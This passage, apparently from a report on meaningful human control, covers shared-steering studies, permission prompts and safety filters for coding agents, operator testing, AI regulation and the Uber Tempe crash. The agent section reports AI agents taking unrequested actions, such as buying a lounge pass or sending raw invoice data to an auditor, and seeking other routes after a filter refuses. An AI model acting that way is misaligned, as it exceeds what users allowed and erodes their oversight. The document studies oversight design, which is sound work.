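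The best evidence on benefits and after-effects comes from a 2015 simulator experiment by Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter. Thirty-two people drove without guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two systems that acted only once the car had strayed more than half a metre. All the guidance systems prevented large deviations, but continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle of the lane. When the researchers switched it off without warning, drivers briefly steered worse. The two systems that acted only beyond half a metre had no such after-effect.

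Continuous guidance therefore seems to have a milder form of the problem with full automation. Drivers start to rely on the help and have to readjust when it disappears. The effect was brief, but it could still last through a short bend, and a system may switch off in a bend if it can no longer detect the lane markings.

Some researchers adjust the guidance to how firmly the driver grips the wheel, which they estimate from electrical activity in the forearm muscles. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), drivers steered with less effort when the guidance weakened as their grip tightened. This rule is sensible because a driver who grips harder usually wants more control. But a frightened driver may also grip harder, and the guidance would then weaken when it might help.

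*Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) tested 18 people changing lanes in a simulator. Their workload and risk of leaving the lane were lower with guidance that adapted to their muscles than with fixed guidance or none, whether or not they were distracted. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. This helps if the car is steering correctly, but it also suggests that they had handed over part of the driving without deciding to.

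The driver and the car can also disagree. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes disagreement about the manoeuvre itself from disagreement about the path to take while overtaking. A driver who wants a little more room can easily overcome a weak torque. But if the driver tries to overtake while the car steers to stay behind, one of them has to give way, because a compromise could leave the vehicle between two lanes, like the wheelchair that steers into the pillar.

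*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) proposes that the automation should yield when the driver steers firmly enough and take more authority when the driver does not. This study and the one on overtaking use computer models of drivers, so they can show whether a controller hands over control smoothly, but not whether a real driver would misunderstand its push, fight it or give in.

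### Permission prompts for software agents

Software agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many ask the user for permission before each risky action. This puts a human in the loop but has the same problem as the insurance alerts, because nearly all the requests are harmless.

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's description of the filter, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than trust.

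An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command, while an automatic filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

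Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want fewer prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over a session, since people who approve everything quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner. But the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, so developers who refused three times as many would still approve most of them.

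People catch a larger share of bad requests when such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these. The tasks and participants differ too much for a direct comparison with Anthropic's testers, but experiments in which every second or third request is bad probably overstate how well human reviewers do at work.

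Prompts are often hard to judge as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went through automatically, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

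Hossain and colleagues tested how much people benefit from better prompts. In their example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the report's data came from. Eighty people each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screen designs.

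| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens, so a single summary sentence may be too short for such cases.

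The better screens also took twice as long as the simplest one and raised people's workload ratings from 27 to about 43 out of 100. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. People can give each prompt that much thought only if the system shows prompts much less often.

### Asking less often

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. In Yan's study, a second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about.

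The 40 per cent includes everything that the "never" rules blocked, so the result cannot be explained by the most cautious people choosing "never" and leaving only willing people to see the prompts. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but the study is still a reason not to assume that people who see fewer prompts will consider the remaining ones more carefully.

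A third group judged only the 10 of 18 actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 54 per cent, not far below the figure for people who had judged all 18. Screening therefore looks more promising than rules, at least when the screening model misses nothing.

The system can also ask the operator to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* mentions Devin, a coding agent that asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. They evidently read the plans more closely, though many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous. A good plan can still be carried out badly, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only the results does not reliably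 catch agents' errors either.

That is a reason to check some steps in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate which ones. Because an early error can spoil everything after it, they compare the time a check takes with the expected time to find a mistake and redo the later steps. If an agent gets each step of an eight-step shopping task right 87.5 per cent of the time, it has only a 34 per cent chance of completing the task without error, and a few checks along the way are worthwhile.

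In a test with 48 people, scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. The time fell by about 29 per cent when an error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5 per cent when it came late. Six of every seven tasks contained an error, which favours checking. With a reliable agent, the model would schedule very few checks, because it is based only on time. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

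Anthropic's automatic mode goes furthest in reducing prompts. When the filter blocks an action, Claude Code tries a safer way, and it asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting the user. Repeated blocks are a good reason to call a person because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents tend to look for another route after a refusal.

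But nobody sees a dangerous action that the filter misses, and an agent that makes one serious mistake may never reach three blocks. Anthropic reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in automatic mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, possibly for different kinds of work, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

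Hossain and colleagues suggest making better use of the user's attention by sending them the cases that the monitor reports it lacks the evidence to decide, with an explanation of what is missing. If the system prompted users only in these cases and before irreversible actions, there would be few enough prompts for people to read the evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that a prompt should show whether the user could undo the action. If a backup exists, an agent could then rename a file without asking, but it would have to stop before sending the auditor a report it had built from raw invoices.

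## Testing whether the operator is in control

A well-designed prompt is useful only if people who read it stop bad requests, and the same is true of displays, alarms and limits. Before claiming that an operator has meaningful human control, the designer has to test the operator and the machine together. The tracking and tracing conditions are too abstract to measure directly, so researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn them into something a tester can check.

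### Four properties to look for

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four properties from the two conditions:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and the machine stays inside it. Engineers already use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as a dry motorway. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure somebody, but its owner ought to use it on nails.
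2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. They lack this if the driver thinks the car is steering while the car has left the steering to the driver.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible. Those people must be aware of their responsibility when they make a decision, and an investigator must be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

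The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because outsiders must be able to inspect the links. For a self-steering car, a tester could look for evidence like this:

| Property | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The car refuses to steer itself in fog it cannot handle | It carries on in the fog, or nobody decided how closely it may pass a cyclist |
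| Compatible pictures | When the tester pauses a simulation, the driver knows who is steering and what the car has detected | The driver assumes the car has detected a motorcyclist who is missing from its log |
| Ability and authority | Drivers notice planted failures and correct them in time | They notice too late, or the steering wheel resists them |
| Links to people | For any braking event, an investigator can find who set the threshold, and that person understood the risk | The engineer who set it thought that the driver would be responsible |

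Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. They do not say how much of each property a system needs. A tester can therefore be more confident in failing a system than in passing one. For example, an employer who approves a program's ranking of job applicants without assessing any of them has authority but is not using any ability to judge the ranking. The system therefore fails the third property, however good the program's records are.

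The first property is the hardest to test because people disagree about what a machine ought to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the machine's moral boundaries will stay blurred, and want people to decide when it should depart from them.

### Who else to test

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) arranges the influences on a car by their distance from its operation. *Proximal* control comes from the driver, the car's software and perhaps a remote supervisor. *Distal* control comes from designers, trainers, regulators and society, whose decisions usually take longer to affect what happens on the road.

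Calvert also distinguishes two ways for control to improve. In proximal updating, the driver or the machine learns from experience. In distal updating, somebody deliberately changes the software, the training or the rules. To apply the framework, a designer works through five tasks:

- listing the parts of the system, including the organisations around it;
- finding out who controls it from close by, and how they learn;
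- finding out who influences it from a distance, and what they can change;
- following the chain of control from each person to the machine, and looking for backups;
- checking where human reasons enter the machine's design.

A tester can check the chain by following one problem along it, such as drivers' complaints that the car brakes for shadows. It counts in the system's favour if the complaints reach an engineer who can change the software and drivers then hear about the change, and against it if the complaints stop at a call centre. The Boeing 737 MAX would have failed this kind of check because the officials responsible for pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become. A test driver can check the backup by ignoring a request to take over and seeing whether the car stops safely.

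The framework is too optimistic about learning from experience. Calvert expects users to become more capable with experience, but some of the Autopilot drivers in the insurers' study learned that they could satisfy the attention sensor by nudging the wheel. A tester should therefore check whether experienced users catch more or fewer failures than beginners. Calvert acknowledges that the tracking condition is difficult to capture in the framework, and that researchers are still working out how to measure the amount of control. The framework helps a tester decide what to examine, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing.

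### The Delft simulator study

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, by Ashwin George, Lucas Suryana and colleagues, tries to measure parts of the last three properties in a driving simulator. It leaves out the first because the two steering systems it compares have the same domain.

Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from Delft's student and research community, drove a simulated rural road in a virtual-reality headset. Their car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and the other traffic to 40, so they repeatedly had to overtake in the opposite lane. After some practice, each person drove once by hand and eight times with automation, in random order. Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the car steered together, and four used traded control, in which only one of them steered at a time. Each drive lasted about 103 seconds.

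In every automated drive, the car behaved as if it had not detected one of the motorcyclists and steered towards a collision without warning. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position and told participants beforehand that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers then looked for links between these ratings and the steering data.

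Drivers reacted faster to the failure under haptic shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers detected reactions in the two modes. Under shared control they looked for the first opposing force, and under traded control for the moment when the driver took authority from the car. Drivers also stayed further from a collision under shared control, measured by the shortest time remaining before the car would have hit the motorcyclist. This difference was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations, but it does not depend on how the researchers defined a reaction.

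Participants also felt more in control under haptic shared control, understood the car better and trusted it more. The researchers had made no predictions about these ratings, so they treat the differences as tentative. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between specific ratings and measures of behaviour, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt the car had understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Participants' comments were consistent with this. Several complained of steering forces that opposed what they wanted to do, while some took a light wheel or an immediate handover as a sign that the car understood them.

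But the car followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and did not adapt to individual drivers. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood just by making the wheel easier to turn. That may be worth doing for comfort, but a tester should not count the feeling as evidence that the car meets the tracking condition.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.01). Complacency is one possible explanation, since people who feel in control may watch less carefully. George and colleagues doubt it because haptic shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But their analysis already adjusts for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain differences between drives in the same mode.

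They also suggest that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which may feel more like control than small early ones. The timing of the question could add to this effect, because participants gave their ratings after the drive, when some had just made a dramatic recovery.

The result may also be a coincidence, since one or two of 15 tested links can easily look significant by chance. A common correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. The result about feeling understood meets that threshold, but the one about slow reactions does not. Even so, the study does not support the idea that drivers who feel in control react faster.

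George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method. Their sample was small, young and mostly academic, and many participants had little experience with automated cars. The steering systems were deliberately simple, with no warnings or requests to take over. Participants had no brake pedal, which many drivers would have used when a motorcyclist was in the way. They may also have taken more risks because nobody could get hurt.

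The most serious limitation for judging real supervision is how often the car failed. Participants knew that failures were possible and experienced one in each drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. Endsley's automation conundrum suggests that drivers would do worse with a car that rarely fails.

Interviews can cover the everyday use that a 14-minute experiment leaves out. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) analyses interviews with American and Canadian drivers about two Tesla systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Several drivers said they were less prepared to intervene with Autopilot because they trusted it more. Some admitted putting a weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register hands on it. Drivers generally accepted responsibility for what the car did.

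Suryana concludes that neither system fully meets the requirements for meaningful human control. The interviewers had not designed their questions to measure such control, and the drivers may have misremembered or wanted to look careful, but the interviews revealed a problem that steering data alone would miss. Suryana argues that behaviour can show some aspects of tracking but not whether the tracing condition holds, because two drivers can make the same movement with a very different understanding of the car and of their own responsibility. A good test therefore needs both planted failures and questions for the driver.

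### A test with unannounced failures

The designer can build such a test from the list of things the machine does by itself.

1. **Choose the failures.** For each one, the designer works out the operator's time budget. Some of the failures should be silent.
2. **Let people get used to the machine.** The participants should resemble the eventual operators, including the slow ones. They use the machine without incident for as long as they would in practice, and then one failure occurs. They agree beforehand that something unexpected may happen, and hear the details afterwards.
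3. **Record each stage of the response.** The tester notes whether the participant noticed, when they acted, what they did and whether it worked. A driver who sees the motorcyclist and waits for the car to react needs a different remedy from one who never sees the motorcyclist.
4. **Include sessions without a failure.** Somebody who grabs the wheel every minute will catch most failures but get little benefit from the automation, so the tester has to count unnecessary interventions too.
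5. **Test situation awareness.** The tester pauses some sessions and asks what is nearby, what the machine is doing and what will happen next. A separate group should answer these questions, because being questioned makes people more alert.
6. **Ask how much control people feel they have.** This question should come before the failure, among routine ones, so that the outcome does not affect the answer.

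The tester can then compare felt control with actual control. Suppose 60 drivers take part, with these results:

| | Caught the failure | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control | 30 | 10 |
| Did not feel in control | 17 | 3 |

In this example, drivers who felt in control missed 25 per cent of the failures, while the others missed 15 per cent. The groups are too small to show that confidence made anybody worse, but a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have overlooked the ten drivers who felt in control but were not. They are the most worrying because they see no reason to be more careful.

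Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts followed part of this procedure by including one dangerous command among ordinary ones in each session. In some jobs, testing can continue during normal work. Airports check their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and an insurer could plant wrong decisions in its claims queue. Nobody should plant failures in a car on a public road, so manufacturers have to use simulators and test tracks, where people may drive more carefully than usual.

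Planting failures also changes what the test measures. If a program gets one claim a day wrong and the insurer plants ten more, errors become 11 times as common, and the operator will probably look harder for them. This extra vigilance is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the test results will not apply once the insurer stops.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that 60 drivers each face one unannounced failure and all of them catch it. If drivers really miss a share *p* of such failures, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)^60. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely:

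(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect score is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5 per cent. For larger samples without a miss, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the highest compatible miss rate.

| Result | Highest miss rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 misses in 60 trials | 4.9% |
| 1 miss in 60 trials | 7.7% |
| 0 misses in 299 trials | 1.0% |
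| 0 misses in 2,995 trials | 0.1% |

Whether a 5 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose 100,000 cars each spend 300 hours a year on motorways and make one dangerous silent error every 10,000 hours. Their drivers face 3,000 errors a year and, at that miss rate, fail to correct 150 of them. To show that the number is below 30, a manufacturer needs to test about 300 drivers without a single miss or build a car that makes fewer errors.

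The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Ten people who each face six failures also produce 60 trials, but they prove less, because a person who catches one failure is more likely to catch the next. In the extreme case, everybody either always notices or never does. The tester then really has only ten observations, and a miss rate of 26 per cent is still possible. For less extreme cases, a common approximation is

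effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number per person and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between one person's results. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 60 trials are worth about 30, and the possible miss rate is 9.5 per cent.

In repeated trials, people expect another failure after the first, so only the first shows how they react unprepared. The Delft study contains 192 automated drives but only 24 first failures, and even those came after a warning. If all 24 drivers had avoided the motorcyclist the first time, drivers in general could still fail to do so 12 per cent of the time. Repeated trials are more useful for comparing two designs, because each person tries both, which reduces the effect of differences between people.

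### What the rules require

Existing rules require less evidence than this. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024, covers cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, for example by tracking their hands and eyes, and to give increasingly urgent warnings if they are not. Manufacturers must also monitor how the system performs on the road and report safety-critical incidents. Driver monitoring can deal with a driver looking at a phone, but it would not have flagged the attentive drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track.

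Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties would have applied to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act excludes military systems. It also leaves cars to separate vehicle laws, although future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements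 into account.

Calvert considers meaningful human control closely aligned with the Act and suggests using the concept to refine the rules. The second and third of the four properties resemble Article 14's requirements that people understand the system and can intervene. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not prescribe a test with real operators. A provider could therefore supply a clear manual and a stop button without finding out whether operators press the button in time.

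In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such policies assume abilities people do not have. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Requiring them to do so can also give governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm algorithms cause.

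Research on automation bias and permission prompts supports much of this criticism. However, people's ability to oversee a machine also depends on its design. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the best screen as with the simplest one. They still approved too many to be relied on, but the difference is large enough that a regulator needs to know how well people do with the particular system, rather than a general verdict on human oversight.

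Rules could require companies and public bodies to prove that the operator is in control. Under a similar proposal by Green for governments, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the agency's case before it adopted the algorithm.

Such a rule would need to specify the test, or companies could choose an easy one. For example, young volunteers would probably do very well if a carmaker told them to expect failures and then gave them one every two minutes. The regulator should at least require unannounced failures, participants who resemble the real operators, and a main result based only on how each person handles the first failure they face. Companies should repeat the test after major software updates, since operators may become less watchful when the system is more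 reliable. If operators miss too many failures, the company should redesign the system or restrict its use, and stop presenting the operator as a safeguard.

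## Assigning responsibility when the operator could not have known

Uber presented the operator as a safeguard when it tested self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment, and nobody else faced criminal charges. Whether that was fair depends on what Vasquez could have seen, what the car had detected, and what other people at Uber already knew.

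### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, travelling at about 44 miles an hour. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. Without those positions, it could not calculate that she was walking towards the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

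| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected anyone | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle" | Has a clear line of sight, though the car is still in a bend |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Would probably see Herzberg if she looked up |
| 2.6 | Detects a "bicycle" and predicts that it will stay still | Is still looking down |
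| 1.5 | Detects an "other" object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a "bicycle" in its path and holds back the brakes for a second | Receives no alert |
| 1 | Is still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Has no time to react |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 miles an hour | Begins to steer |

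Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits after the delay, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. When the alarm sounded in Tempe, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

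Volvo's collision warning and emergency brake could have helped, but Uber disabled them during tests, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The brake prevented a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

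A driver-facing camera showed that Vasquez looked down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

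Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it. Her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for staff while the show was playing, according to Fox News. If so, Uber's messages may have helped to distract her. No jury assessed this claim, because prosecutors, who had charged her with negligent homicide, accepted a guilty plea to endangerment in July 2023. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15. An Arizona prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

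### Who knew enough to be responsible?

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, but the car gave her no way to know that it had detected something, had repeatedly lost track of it and was now withholding braking. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it, so applying it means checking each candidate.

Vasquez clearly understood her own responsibility. She had at least three weeks' training, had completed the route 73 times with the system on, and worked under a rule against using a phone. Like the drunk driver, she is responsible for an earlier decision, which in her case was to start a show before driving. It is less clear how well she understood the software. An operator who did not know about the one-second delay could easily take the lack of braking to mean there was no danger.

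Uber's engineers did know about the delay, and they knew that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. The design therefore depended on operators watching the road, and somebody had to observe them at work to check that they did.

As the employer, Uber could have checked whether its operators were following its phone rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found that 18 had broken the rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely watched the camera recordings unless somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that they had ever reviewed Vasquez's. In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no manager whose sole job was to assess the safety of the tests.

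If one manager knew both that the car needed an attentive operator and that operators were using their phones, the tracing condition was met and that manager bears much of the responsibility. If nobody knew both, senior managers are to blame for running tests on public roads without making anyone consider the two facts together. After the crash Uber adopted ordinary remedies. It removed the delay, left Volvo's emergency brake on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

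The regulators knew too little about the car to meet the tracing condition. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and the federal government only invited them to submit a safety assessment. Officials are therefore responsible mainly for failing to ask for more information. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. By law, these findings are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or legal liability.

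### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and influence its behaviour well enough. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can, but a machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so in some cases neither has enough control to be held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

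The Tempe crash is mostly not a case of this kind. People chose to suppress braking, to switch off Volvo's system and not to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but everyone involved knew that a system under development would make mistakes. Engineers can still be responsible for safeguarding against mistakes they cannot individually predict.

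This reply makes Matthias's gap smaller without closing it. If a company takes every reasonable precaution and an unforeseeable error still kills somebody, it would be unfair to blame anyone for the death. The victim's family can still receive compensation, however, even if nobody is criminally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over what happened.

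*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises almost the opposite worry, that people will blame the nearest person for a failure that person could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation left out the designers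 of the control room and the managers who had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes.

Elish also mentions the Tempe crash, which fits her description because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat. But Vasquez could have got accurate information by looking through the windscreen, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were misled by the instruments they were watching. The idea of a moral crumple zone is a good reason to suspect that an operator has taken too much of the blame. To confirm it, an investigator has to compare the blame with the time, information and ability the operator had.

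### Blaming drivers who could not take over

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public makes this comparison. They gave 250 people online a short description of a crash. In each version, the car had driven itself well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not take over.

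The researchers wrote five versions and showed each to 50 people. In one, the driver had been paying full attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a short or a long time, either because they chose to use the car's entertainment system or because their mind wandered. Participants rated the driver's awareness of the situation and ability to intervene on 100-point scales, then rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were.

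Participants held the driver mainly responsible, rating the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, but whether the drivers had chosen the distraction made no significant difference.

Participants realised that distracted drivers were less aware and less able to take over, but this hardly affected how much they blamed the drivers. The researchers estimated that participants would give a driver they considered 50 points less able only about 3.5 points less blame, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also did not shift the blame to the manufacturer.

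The study's questions were about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have reported what they believed the law to be. They also read only a few sentences and learned nothing about how the manufacturer had designed the car. The finding is still a good reason for courts to hear expert evidence on how long drivers need to take over, because jurors may otherwise give little weight to a driver's inability to do so in time.

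Beckers and colleagues assume that blame should match a driver's ability to avoid the crash. This assumption is too simple for a driver who chose the distraction, as the case of the drunk driver shows, but it is much more convincing for the attentive driver and the one whose mind wandered.

### When disclosure shifts responsibility

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* notes that manufacturers frequently use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility, while drivers often do not understand how well they or the car can react. The argument for a disclaimer is that people who know a machine's limits and use it anyway accept the consequences.

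Holding operators responsible for a limitation they were told about is reasonable if they can still act on the information. Suppose a manual warns that a car may not detect cyclists in the dark. A driver who has read the warning can leave the system off on an unlit road at night, and is largely to blame for a crash after switching it on there.

The manual's warning is much less useful once the system is on and a cyclist appears, because it gives the driver no more time to react. Suppose the cyclist becomes visible 4 seconds ahead and the driver must start braking within 2 seconds. A person driving by hand who needs 1.5 seconds to react has half a second to spare. A supervising driver with the same reaction time who first waits one second to see whether the car will brake reacts half a second too late.

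Information may also be useless because the operator can no longer act on it. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, for example, had Boeing's description of MCAS but were already flying too fast to correct the tail by hand. Disclosure shifts responsibility to operators only if they had the time and capacity to use what they learned, beforehand or while the machine was running.

*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, applies a similar test. They argue that it is wrong to blame a death on users' inattention if the users never had a real chance to intervene. They also consider making users share the cost of accidents without blaming them, which a society could do through compulsory insurance.

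By this test, Uber's instruction to watch the road made Vasquez responsible for watching it, since she had the time and ability to do so, but not for the one-second delay or the missing emergency brake, which she could not control.

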